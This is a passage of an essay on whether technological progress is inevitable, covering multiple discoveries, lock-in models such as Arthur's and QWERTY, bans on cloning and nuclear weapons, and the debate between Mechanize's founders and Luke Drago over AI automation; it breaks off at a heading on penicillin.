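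### How many multiples chance would produce

Multiples can be common even if no particular discovery is assured. Suppose ten teams work separately on a problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it. On average, one team will succeed, but there is a 35% chance that none will, a 39% chance that exactly one will and a 26% chance that two or more will.

With many teams, each of which has a small chance, the results approach the Poisson distribution. If $\mu$ is the average number of times people make a discovery, the probability that they make it exactly $k$ times is

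$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

For $\mu=1$, this gives a 37% chance that a discovery is never made, a 37% chance that it is made once and a 26% chance that it is made more than once. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this with 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples, so that several men reach for the same apple while other apples are left untouched. Price compared the expected numbers with a collection of 264 multiples that Merton had reported in 1961.

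| Number of discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries, with $\mu=1$ | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later fitted the same distribution to larger collections. He argued that chance could explain the pattern even if the discoveries were not inevitable.

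If the model is right, more than a third of the discoveries that were possible at the time did not happen, even though 42% of those that did were multiples. For a discovery to have a 95% chance of being made, $\mu$ would have to be about 3, and then 84% of actual discoveries would be multiples. The share of multiples would therefore be a useful measure of inevitability, but calculating it requires a count of singletons, which is missing.

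The Poisson model also fits Merton's data less well than it appears to, because it predicts about one case with six or more discoverers and Merton had 11. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of large multiples in Merton's collection, in Simonton's list of 1,434, in 880 cases from a database of protein structures and in 624 cases they identified from citation records. They conclude that the Poisson model is wrong but Merton was right about inevitability.

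The second conclusion doesn't follow from the distribution. We would expect an excess of large multiples if some problems attracted many researchers and others almost none, and many discoveries could then be missed. Suppose that half of all possible discoveries have $\mu=1.8$ and the other half have $\mu=0.2$, so that the average is still 1. Multiples then make up 28% of all possible discoveries, slightly more than before, but the share that nobody makes rises from 37% to 49%.

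Merton was more careful about inevitability than some who cite him. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions, because historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. He used this to criticise funders who regarded duplicated research as waste. In the example of the ten teams, a funder who supported only one would avoid all duplication but cut the chance of a solution from 65% to 10%.

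### When two inventions count as one

Any count of multiples depends on how broadly the compiler labels each invention. Ogburn and Thomas's entry for the "process for reduction of aluminum" lists Hall, Héroult and Cowles. But the Cowles brothers heated aluminium ore with carbon and copper in an electric furnace to make an alloy, so their process and product both differed from Hall's and Héroult's. Under "flying machine", Ogburn and Thomas list the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, whose unpiloted models flew but whose full-size aeroplane crashed on take-off. The entry for the incandescent light lists inventors from 1838 and 1846 but omits Edison and Swan.

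Whether the light bulb counts as a multiple invention depends on how the invention is defined. By one count that Kelly cites in *Progression of the Inevitable*, 23 people invented incandescent bulbs before Edison. Lemley says that Edison's contribution was a bamboo fibre that worked better as a filament in a bulb other people had developed. Many people invented a wire that glows when a current passes through it, but far fewer invented a lamp that lasts long enough to sell. A forecaster in 1840 might have confidently predicted the glowing wire and still been wrong by 40 years about when the lamp would arrive.

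Discoveries made centuries apart can also count as simultaneous when they share a broad label. Ogburn and Thomas credit the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years apart.

Some multiples survive a much stricter definition. *Re-inventing Willis* counts a mathematical model as rediscovered only if somebody reached the same result by the same approach. By that definition, seven people or groups still discovered the branching process, which describes how a family or a chain reaction grows or dies out, between the 1840s and 1944. They included physicists, telephone engineers and a statistician interested in genes. It is relatively easy to tell whether two people found the same mathematical result. A strict definition applied to machines would probably leave fewer multiples.

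Li and colleagues tried to avoid such judgements by using citations. A paper scores highly on their measure, the disruption index, if later papers cite it without citing the works it built on. Among 12,564 influential papers with high scores, they treated those that shared a most-cited reference as candidates for the same breakthrough. In a larger set of high-scoring papers, 62% were in the same field as their most-cited reference, compared with the 1.5% expected by chance. But two papers can belong to the same field, and even build on the same work, without reporting the same discovery.

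One of Li and colleagues' two main examples is also doubtful. They present the 1953 papers on DNA by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling as independent discoveries of the double helix, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray evidence before they finished their model. The index can also miss genuine multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that when one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, later papers that cite both make the breakthrough look like a continuation of older work.

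### The Americas and Afro-Eurasia

Unlike Bell and Gray, who read the same journals, the Maya and the Mesopotamians had no contact with each other. People reached the Americas at least 15,000 years ago, and rising seas later covered the land route from Asia. Apart from small exceptions such as the Norse settlement in Newfoundland, societies in the two hemispheres then developed separately until 1492.

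People in the Middle East and the Americas both took up farming, built cities, worked metals and invented writing. Farmers in the Middle East were growing wheat and barley about 11,000 years ago, and farmers in Mexico were growing squash about 1,000 years later. In the Andes, people built the large settlement of Caral around 2600 BC, roughly a millennium after the first Mesopotamian cities. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia shortly before 3000 BC and in Mexico in the first millennium BC. According to Asterisk, writing was invented independently three or four times. The inventors in the two regions could not have communicated, so the comparison is much better evidence of convergence than any list of European scientists who made the same discovery.

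But the societies still had the same human needs and much the same inherited toolkit of stone tools, fire and cordage. They also went through the same global change in climate. Modern humans had existed for some 300,000 years without farming before several separate populations took it up within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The warmer, steadier climate is a likely reason, in which case the timing partly reflects an outside event rather than the pace of technological development itself.

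The similarities found also depend on which societies are compared. The Aztecs and the Spanish had much in common because both were large agricultural states. Aboriginal Australians were largely isolated for about 50,000 years, far longer than the Aztecs, and had no pottery, metalworking or writing when the British arrived. This was because they had fewer plants and animals suitable for domestication and their way of life worked without these technologies, not because they were less inventive or at an earlier stage of the path the Aztecs had followed.

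Nobody in the Americas used wheeled transport or smelted iron before Europeans came. Potters in Mexico made small clay animals with wheels and axles, so they had the idea of a wheel. The usual explanation is that they had no animal to pull a cart, since horses had died out in the Americas and the llama can carry a pack but is too small to pull much. This explains much of the absence, but a wheelbarrow needs no animal, and the Chinese were using them by about the second century AD. *The future of AI is already written*, by Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), lists the wheel among the things that separated civilisations developed independently, which is true of the clay animals but not of wheeled transport. In Afro-Eurasia, wheeled vehicles appeared from Mesopotamia to central Europe within a few centuries around 3500 BC, too close together for archaeologists to tell whether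 people invented them once or several times.

Andean smiths may simply not have had enough time to develop iron smelting before the Spanish arrived in 1532. In Afro-Eurasia, people smelted copper for more than 3,000 years before iron became common. Copper smelting in the Andes seems to go back to the first millennium BC, which gave smiths there about 2,500 years at most. We cannot tell from the record whether they would have started smelting iron in another thousand years or gone on improving their bronze and gold.

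The order of inventions also varied where there was no technical reason for it to be fixed. Mesopotamians smelted copper long before they had writing. The Maya wrote for centuries while making almost no use of metal. The Incas worked metal and ran an empire of perhaps ten million people without writing, keeping their records on knotted cords. People in China made pottery about 20,000 years ago, long before farming, while Middle Eastern farmers grew crops for some 2,000 years before they took up pottery. Writing doesn't require metal, and pottery doesn't require farming, so we would expect these differences from a graph of prerequisites.

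Even metals did not always come in the familiar order. Many societies in sub-Saharan Africa went from stone to iron without a bronze age, much like the world Arthur imagined when his simulated circuits appeared in different orders. However, some of these societies may have learned ironworking from neighbours, and borrowing lets a society skip steps that the original inventors needed.

### Do societies acquire traits in a common order?

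In the 1960s, the American anthropologist Robert Carneiro used a method called Guttman scaling to look for a common order of development across many societies. The researcher records which societies have which traits, then tries to arrange the traits so that any society with a given trait also has all the earlier ones. A perfect scale would suggest that societies acquire the traits in that order. Real data contain exceptions, so the usual standard is that the scale correctly reproduces at least 90% of the entries.

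The order cities, metalworking, writing can be tested against three societies. Mesopotamia in 2500 BC had all three traits and the Incas had the first two, so both fit. The Classic Maya had cities and writing but almost no metalworking, so one of the nine entries is wrong and the order scores 89%. Swapping metalworking and writing would fit the Maya but make the Incas the exception.

Carneiro applied the method to about a hundred societies and several hundred traits, and found that many of the traits formed a good scale. Most of the societies were recent, so he had inferred a historical sequence from societies each observed at one time. To check the sequence, he compared it with the dated history of Anglo-Saxon England, and the two largely agreed. The test was useful but not independent, because the Anglo-Saxons took much of their technology and many of their institutions from the rest of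 Europe.

In *Universal Patterns in Cultural Evolution* (2004), Peter Peregrine, Carol Ember and Melvin Ember used archaeological traditions from different parts of the world, for which excavators can often date when a trait arrived. These traits also formed a good scale, with pottery, domesticated plants or animals and settled life towards the beginning, and states, writing and money towards the end. When Peregrine and his colleagues followed individual regions through time, the traits mostly appeared in that order.

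A high score can be weak evidence that societies acquire traits in a set order. If 95 out of 100 societies have a trait, a researcher who guesses that all of them have it will be right 95% of the time without knowing its place in a sequence. Very common and very rare traits therefore raise the score whatever the history was. Some of the order is also close to true by definition. A state needs a sizeable population to govern, and that population needs a reliable food supply, so states are unlikely to have been common before food production.

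Borrowing is the more serious problem. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across societies in 1888, Galton asked how many of his cases were independent, and anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. If ten kingdoms learned writing and coinage from the same neighbour, they would look like ten confirmations of one sequence but should count as only one. Ogburn thought that societies had borrowed far more often than they had invented. Choosing societies that are far apart doesn't fully solve the problem, because most of the Old World had been exchanging crops, metals and ideas for thousands of years. As few as two fully separate histories may have reached cities, which makes it hard to establish a law.

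The studies support a rough order in which food production comes before cities and states. They can't establish the order of traits that don't depend on one another, and most of the choices a forecaster would care about involve such traits.

### Inventions that came late

Some inventions appeared long after their prerequisites. The hourglass is first attested in a painting of 1338, some 1,300 years after blown glass, and may have come so late because few people needed one. Water clocks kept time well enough on land but not on a rolling ship, and sandglasses appear in the accounts of English ships within a few years of the painting.

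The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* mentions several other candidates, including the cotton gin, the threshing machine and the semaphore. Claude Chappe opened a line of semaphore towers between Paris and Lille in 1794. An operator set the position of wooden arms, and the next operator read them through a telescope and copied them. The parts had been available since the telescope appeared in 1608, and Robert Hooke had described a similar system to the Royal Society in 1684. Hooke lacked a government willing to pay for a chain of towers, but Chappe found one in revolutionary France, which was at war with most of its neighbours.

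How long an invention was delayed depends on how the invention is defined, just as the number of multiples does. Another Roots of Progress essay, *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, therefore calls for precision in these arguments. In 1817, Karl von Drais built a wooden two-wheeler that the rider pushed along with his feet. A medieval carpenter had every material it needed, so that version of the bicycle came centuries late. The safety bicycle of 1885 came more or less on time, because manufacturers had only recently learned to make its steel frame, ball bearings and chain cheaply and well.

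Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier, and found that most could not. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine that was light for its power. Such engines arrived around 1880, so the earliest feasible date for powered flight was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903.

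This is probably right as a rough generalisation, and it fits the aluminium case. But the method is biased towards short delays. Almost any machine contains some fairly recent part, which is easy to name in hindsight as the missing prerequisite. An engine was necessary for powered flight but not for a glider, which people could have built from wood and cloth long before the 19th century. The survey also covers only things that somebody eventually invented, so it leaves out anything useful that we could have made since 1950 but still haven't thought of, even though that delay would already be decades long.

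Forecasters can most safely predict that a technology will not appear before its prerequisites, provided they have identified those prerequisites correctly. When the last prerequisite arrives and many people already want the result, as with cheap aluminium, it is reasonable to expect the invention within a decade or two. If few people are looking for it or nobody is willing to pay for it, the wait could be centuries.

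We can't tell from this whether there was another way to get there. Hall and Héroult had learned from the same chemical tradition, and Bell and Gray had started from the same telegraph problem. Their agreement shows where those starting points tended to lead in 1886 and 1876, but not where inventors would have ended up if they had started elsewhere.

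## Lock-in, prices and bans: could the path have been different?

People who start from the same tools and problems often invent the same things, but they might still be able to choose a different route deliberately. Barnett and colleagues, the three founders of Mechanize, a company that works to automate labour, argue in an October 2025 essay that people can't. They write that, whatever anyone decides, people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and in "roughly the same way". They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers only delay the water.

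Barnett and colleagues, whose essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, expect competition to bring full automation by AI eventually. They think the only choice is whether to speed it up. To people who hope companies will build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, they reply that a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners.

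### Claims about order, timing and control

The claim about order is right about prerequisites, since nobody could have built a telescope before learning to grind lenses. But prerequisites leave much of the order open, and societies without contact with each other took up writing and metalworking in different orders. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, argues similarly that in computer security, nothing forces people to develop new attacks before new defences. Drago also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that acts on behalf of individual users.

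Barnett and colleagues claim that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Drago replies that AI arrived early because of particular decisions. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable, and donors backed OpenAI without expecting a return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, but he has no way of measuring what would have happened without them. The two accounts are compatible, since computing power could have determined the earliest possible date, and people's decisions could have determined how long after that date AI arrived.

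Barnett and colleagues claim that bans and regulations can delay a technology but not prevent it. They later restrict this to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Drago objects that this is a much narrower claim, and he is right, because most technologies have rivals that do nearly the same job.

Admitting that bans cause delays also undermines the claim about order. If one technology would arrive in 2030 and an unrelated one in 2040, a ban that delays the first until 2045 reverses their order. The order could stay the same only if every delay were short or all technologies were delayed together.

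Drago also argues that people who truly believed in inevitability would not recruit for their cause. This objection is weak because people can want something inevitable to happen sooner, as Mechanize's founders say they do.

### How two random customers can settle a market

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how small accidents could decide between two technologies that do the same job. Arthur drafted the model in 1983 at IIASA, a research institute in Austria, but getting it into a leading economics journal took six years and 14 rewrites.

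In the model, technologies A and B are both replacing an obsolete one. Customers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each must choose at once and never switches. Half the customers are type R, who initially prefer A, and half are type S, who initially prefer B. The two types arrive in random order. Each purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later customers, for example because its makers learn to improve it.

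Here is a small version with made-up numbers, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of customers who have already bought A and B:

| Customer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R | $10 + 2n_A$ | $5 + 2n_B$ |
| S | $7 + 2n_A$ | $10 + 2n_B$ |

If the first customer is an R, she buys A. If the second is an S, he compares 9 points for A with 10 for B and buys B, and the technologies are level again. But if the second customer is another R, A is two ahead. The next S gets 11 points from A and 10 from B, so he buys A even though he originally preferred B. From then on everyone buys A and its lead keeps growing, which is called lock-in. B can win in the same way, but it needs a lead of three, because R customers prefer A by 5 points and each purchase adds only 2.

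Until one of these thresholds is reached, A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. If A needs a lead of $k_A$ to win and B needs a lead of $k_B$, then

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{k_B}{k_A + k_B} = \frac{3}{2+3} = 60\%$$

(The online guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* has this formula the wrong way round, so it gives B's chance rather than A's.) Lock-in takes $k_A \times k_B = 6$ customers on average, and in a quarter of runs the first two customers lock in A.

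When A and B have been bought equally often, A is worth 8.5 points to the average customer and B is worth 7.5. Yet B takes over the market in 40% of runs. Someone who knew every number in the table could predict that one technology would win, but not which one.

The example also shows why the timing of a policy matters. When two customers have bought A and none have bought B, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would persuade an S customer to buy B. Once 20 have bought A and none have bought B, the subsidy would have to be more than 37 points.

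Accidents matter more when learning is stronger. In simulations for his thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, the economist Robin Cowan found that stronger learning brought lock-in sooner and made an inferior winner more likely. The same happens in the model here. If each purchase adds half a point, lock-in takes 77 customers on average and B wins 39% of the time. If each adds six points, the first customer's choice determines the winner, and B wins half the time.

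Lock-in depends on a technology becoming more valuable as more people use it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives hydroelectric power as a case where value falls with use, because the best dam sites go first. When value falls, two competing technologies share the market in a predictable way. They can also share it if the gains from learning run out early enough. The model leaves out some ways of escaping lock-in. Customers cannot delay their choice, and nobody owns either technology, so no company can sell the better one at a loss until it catches up.

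### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. By the usual account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. Remington manufactured the typewriter, typists learned its layout, and employers bought machines that typists could use. Later typewriters didn't jam in the same way, but the layout stayed. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. Arthur mentions that it was reportedly 35% faster.

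The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in 1985. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s suggesting that an employer who retrained typists on Dvorak's keyboard would recover the cost within ten days after they returned to full-time work. If so, a worse keyboard had dominated the market for decades.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had not compared similar groups of typists, and that Dvorak, then a Navy expert on efficient movement, had apparently been involved in the tests. In a 1956 study for the US government, ten typists needed about a month of retraining to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. With further practice, they improved less than a group who had stayed with QWERTY.

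Liebowitz and Margolis also had a good economic argument. A company with a large typing pool could have retrained its own staff and kept the profit, without waiting for anyone else to switch. If retraining really paid for itself in ten days, it is hard to explain why so few companies did it. The evidence that QWERTY won despite being inferior is poor, although both IIASA and the online guide to Arthur's model still present it that way.

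QWERTY may still have won by accident. Forty keys can be arranged in more than 10^47 ways, and many must be about as good as Sholes's. Liebowitz and Margolis asked whether the market had made a costly mistake that somebody could have corrected. For prediction, it matters more whether anyone in 1870 could have named the winner, and nobody could have. Clocks are a simpler example. A 15th-century clock in Florence cathedral has a hand that turns anticlockwise. Arthur writes that this convention disappeared after about 1550, although neither direction is better.

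### Why most reactors use ordinary water

The choice of nuclear reactor matters more widely than the choice of keyboard layout, because it affects costs, safety and fuel supplies for decades. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron, or combine a gas coolant with graphite. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

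Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the reversal largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarines. The Navy needed a compact reactor, which a power station does not. When the United States wanted a civilian plant quickly, the naval design was the most advanced available, so it became the basis for the plant that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. American manufacturers then sold light-water plants at home and in Europe, gaining experience with each one. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

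This resembles Arthur's model, except that the early lead was not random. The Navy had good reasons for its choice. A forecaster who knew that the Navy would pay for much of the early development might have predicted the result, but could not have done so from physics alone.

Cowan treats light-water reactors as an inferior technology, but this is hard to establish because nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers. Britain persisted with gas cooling, and its Dungeness B station first produced electricity 18 years after construction began. Canada did better with heavy water and still uses it, so the lock-in was never complete.

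Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this and reply that the world still got nuclear power. The case shows that early decisions affected which version of a technology spread, which counts against "roughly the same way", but it doesn't show that there would have been no reactors without the Navy.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Cars also had competing power sources in the 1890s: steam, electricity and petrol. Arthur suggests that petrol gained a decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. A century later, prices could still change what car makers tried to invent.

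Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested whether firms facing higher fuel prices filed different patents two years later. They studied car patents from 80 countries, classing those on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on combustion engines as dirty. As one of the researchers, Hémous (2024), explains in *Green Innovation*, car makers sell in several countries, so each firm faced its own average fuel price, depending on which markets mattered to it. The researchers used these differences between firms because many other things changed between years of expensive and cheap fuel.

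Their main estimates imply that a 10% higher fuel price led to roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. A firm with 10 clean and 100 dirty patents would instead have about 11 and 94. Prices changed the direction of invention, but firms also tended to continue with the kind of technology they had patented before and that other inventors around them were working on. Reversing an established lead would therefore take a large or lasting price change.

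Barnett and colleagues might see this as support for their view that economic incentives drive technology. But they call those incentives "unavoidable", and the prices in this study include fuel taxes, which governments choose. The study is weaker evidence that policy can open a completely new branch of the technology tree, because electric cars had existed since 1881 and higher prices encouraged work on a known alternative. Patents also measure attempts at invention, and many patented ideas never reach a car.

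### What made solar panels cheaper

Renewable energy is Drago's main example of deliberate steering. He argues that governments and investors supported it until it could compete with fossil fuels. He overstates the result when he says renewables produce close to half of all electricity. Worldwide, they make up nearly half of generating capacity but produce about a third of the electricity.

The cost per watt of solar modules fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik used an equation for that cost to calculate how much each change had contributed. The variables included the price of silicon, the amount of silicon used, the size of the factory and the share of sunlight that the module turned into electricity. Better conversion of sunlight contributed the most, accounting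 for almost a quarter of the fall.

They then looked for the causes of these changes, and attributed about 60% of the fall to research and development and about 20% to larger factories, whose effect came mostly after 2001. Companies paid for much of the research and for the factories because they expected to sell more panels, and subsidies in countries such as Germany and Japan had created many of those sales. Kavlak and her colleagues therefore credit market-building policies with a key role.

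The calculation explains how the cost fell, but not what would have happened without subsidies. Solar cells had powered satellites since 1958, and some buyers far from a power grid would have paid for them anyway, so cheap panels would probably have arrived eventually. But if they had come 20 years later, power companies would have burned more coal in the meantime and built more coal plants that were still running when the panels arrived.

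### Cloning, nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Subsidies can speed up a technology, but Barnett and colleagues focus mainly on attempts to stop one. They mention laws against exporting British machinery in the early 19th century, which smugglers evaded, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They also say that Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. That was true in much of northern Europe, but censorship and persecution largely stopped Protestantism in Spain and Italy. Those rulers were also trying to control what printers published rather than eliminate printing.

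Human cloning is the hardest case for Barnett and colleagues, who concede that it looks like a genuine counterexample. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method two decades later. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view.

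This is plausible. A clone of a brilliant physicist would need about 25 years to grow up and might choose a different career. Another, simpler reason for the restraint is that Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and few people would accept such odds for a child. Cloning is therefore weak evidence about whether a ban would hold against a technology that worked well and that many people wanted. A generation may be too short to count as stopping a technology, but a delay that long would give people decades to prepare for advanced AI.

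Their answer for nuclear power is that countries could restrict it because they had coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams instead. The substitutes certainly helped. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while neighbouring Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and still meets its demand for electricity without them. Restrictions were not the only limit on nuclear power in the United States, where utilities also cancelled reactors because costs had risen and demand was growing more slowly than they had expected.

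But governments can help create substitutes. Solar power was a very expensive replacement for coal in 1980 and a cheap one by 2020, partly because of government support. A government that wants to restrict a technology later can start by making an alternative cheaper now. The essay distinguishes between replaceable and irreplaceable technologies, but it understates how much policy can influence which technologies are replaceable.

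They regard nuclear weapons as the real test, because no conventional weapon comes close in power. The evidence is mixed. Several countries built the bomb, and no treaty has undone the invention. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today only nine do. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Sweden, South Korea and Brazil had the means to pursue a bomb and stopped. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

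Some of this restraint was also possible because South Korea and other allies could rely on American protection instead of their own nuclear weapons. Still, the history of the bomb suggests that limiting how many people have an invention and what they do with it may partly succeed even when preventing the invention fails.

Politics also helped decide the order in which nuclear technologies appeared. Physicists had a working reactor in Chicago in December 1942. The first bomb was tested in 1945, but no reactor generated electricity until 1951. In a world at peace, power stations might well have come before weapons.

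### A claim that allows any delay

Drago complains that the essay's position is unfalsifiable. Any technology that people develop counts as inevitable, and if they don't develop one, a defender can always reply that it offered no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed, however long the delay.

A testable version of the claim would need a deadline and an independent measure of advantage. Researchers could list technologies whose prerequisites already exist and ask judges to rate how large and how quick the benefits would be, before anyone knows which will succeed. They could then record which ones governments try to stop and check after 20 years which have appeared. If highly rated technologies appeared about as often and as soon with restrictions as without them, that would support the essay's claim. If many of the restricted ones were still missing or had arrived much later,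 that would count against it. Nobody has done this. The essay's historical examples are a poor substitute because its authors chose them knowing how they had turned out.

The idea of a fixed end point also assumes that people survive to reach it. Other critics of the essay point to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war, and any later convergence would not have helped the people killed in it.

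Even if every technology on the tree is eventually developed, it matters whether a defence arrives before the dangerous technology it protects against. If the dangerous technology appeared in year 10 and the defence in year 15, people would be exposed for five years. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years would cut this to two, provided that work on the defence continued. If nobody could develop the defence without first studying the danger, the delay would postpone both and help much less. Drago and others call trying to develop the protective technology first "differential technological development".

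He also thinks that whether assistance or automation comes first could have lasting effects on AI. Products that assist workers have many potential customers while people still earn wages, and their makers could use those sales to improve them. If automation came first, he argues, the market for assistance might shrink before the products became good enough to compete. There is little evidence yet for this kind of lock-in. Assistants and fully automated systems often run on the same underlying models, so progress in one can also improve the other, which makes lock-in less likely.

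Where lock-in is strong, though, a temporary ban can have a permanent effect. In the small version of Arthur's model, A wins 60% of the time if both technologies go on sale together. If a government bans A until the first three customers have bought B, B has a large enough lead to win every time, even after the ban ends.

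## Discoveries that nobody was aiming for

A government can't subsidise or ban a technology that nobody has thought of. In the 1850s nobody had thought of the electronic computer, but a glassblower in Bonn was already making a distant ancestor of the vacuum tubes used in early ones. Stories like this are the main evidence that people can't foresee a technology's descendants. The strength of that evidence depends on what the people in the stories were trying to do.

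### Unsought results and unexpected routes

An unexpected and useful discovery is often called serendipity. In *Serendipity*, the innovation scholar Ohid Yaqub (2018) compared more than a hundred examples, starting from the files that Merton had kept on the subject for decades. He sorted them into four types by whether the discoverers were working on a defined problem, and whether they solved that problem or a different one. He named each type after someone who had written about it.

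| Search | What the discovery solved | Yaqub's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The problem in hand, by an unexpected route | Mertonian | Vulcanised rubber |
| Targeted | A different problem | Walpolian | Viagra, from trials of a heart drug |
| Untargeted | A problem that already existed | Bushian | X-rays |
| Untargeted | A problem that came up later | Stephanian | Safety glass |

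Charles Goodyear had spent years trying to make rubber that could stand heat when he got it by accident, after a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov, who isolated graphene in 2004, were trying to make graphite very thin, and they used adhesive tape because microscopists already cleaned graphite with it. In both cases someone could have predicted the result but probably not the method. Édouard Bénédictus, by contrast, was not looking for safety glass when he dropped a flask in 1903 and noticed that a film left inside by an evaporated solution held the pieces together. He learned only afterwards how badly flying glass injured people in car accidents.

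Yaqub points out that a discovery's type can depend on how much of the story we include. The moment at the stove looks like pure accident unless we include the earlier years of work, which make it a targeted search. Constantin Fahlberg discovered saccharin during general research on sugar, which seems untargeted if we leave out that a sugar importer was paying for it. Yaqub also concludes that serendipity is not automatically an argument for untargeted research, since two of his four types occur when people are pursuing a goal.

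### From glowing tubes to the computer

Heinrich Geissler made his gas-filled tubes in 1857 for Julius Plücker, a physicist in Bonn who wanted to study how electricity passes through thin gas. The tube was a research instrument from the start, though many people also bought it as an ornament, and Asterisk calls it a curiosity. Plücker found that a magnet could move the glow near the negative electrode. Other physicists pumped more air out of their tubes to find out what caused the glow. In 1897 J. J. Thomson, who was trying to settle whether the "cathode rays" in such tubes were waves or particles, showed that they behaved like particles, now called electrons, that are much lighter than any atom.

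The diode came more directly from the light bulb. In the early 1880s Edison wanted to know why his bulbs blackened inside. He sealed an extra electrode into one and found that a current crossed the vacuum from the hot filament to the electrode, but not the other way. He patented this as a way to monitor voltage and did little more with it. The English engineer John Ambrose Fleming examined similar bulbs while advising Edison's company in London. By 1904 he was working for Marconi's radio company, which needed a more reliable detector. A radio signal makes a current swing back and forth too fast for a meter to follow, so Fleming wanted a device that would pass current in only one direction. He remembered the bulbs and turned one into the thermionic diode.

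Geissler's pump may have mattered more to the diode than his tube did. He had built a mercury pump to empty the tubes, and Edison's laboratory combined it with a later design by Hermann Sprengel to get a vacuum good enough for a long-lasting light bulb. The diode also needed a good vacuum. The physics of cathode rays helped people understand how the diode worked, but Fleming could have built it without that knowledge.

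In 1906 the American inventor Lee de Forest added a third electrode to the tube, hoping to make a better radio detector. He wrongly thought the device needed some gas to work. The telephone company AT&T had to strengthen signals along the way to carry calls across the United States, so its physicist Harold Arnold removed the remaining gas, which made the tube a dependable amplifier. The line from New York to San Francisco opened in 1915. The same tube could also act as a switch, because a small voltage on the third electrode could turn a larger current on or off. In 1918 William Eccles and Frank Jordan connected two tubes into a circuit that stayed in whichever of two states it had last entered. In the 1930s physicists built electronic circuits to count particles.

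Nobody set out to build an electronic computer until then. In the late 1930s, John Atanasoff began building a machine to solve sets of equations. Tommy Flowers, a British Post Office engineer who had used tubes as switches in telephone exchanges, built Colossus in 1943 to help break a German cipher. ENIAC, completed in 1945 with about 18,000 tubes, was meant to calculate tables for aiming artillery.

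Almost everyone in this history had a definite purpose, and most of them achieved it or something close to it. For about the first 70 years, none of them was trying to build a computer. This supports Stanley and Lehman's claim that the stepping stones to a distant invention don't resemble it, but it is weak evidence for exploring without any goal.

There would still have been computers in the 1940s without the vacuum tubes that descended from Geissler's, but they would have been very slow. In 1941 Konrad Zuse completed a programmable computer in Berlin that used telephone relays. It took most of a second to add two numbers, while ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes, could do 5,000 additions a second.

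### Penicillin

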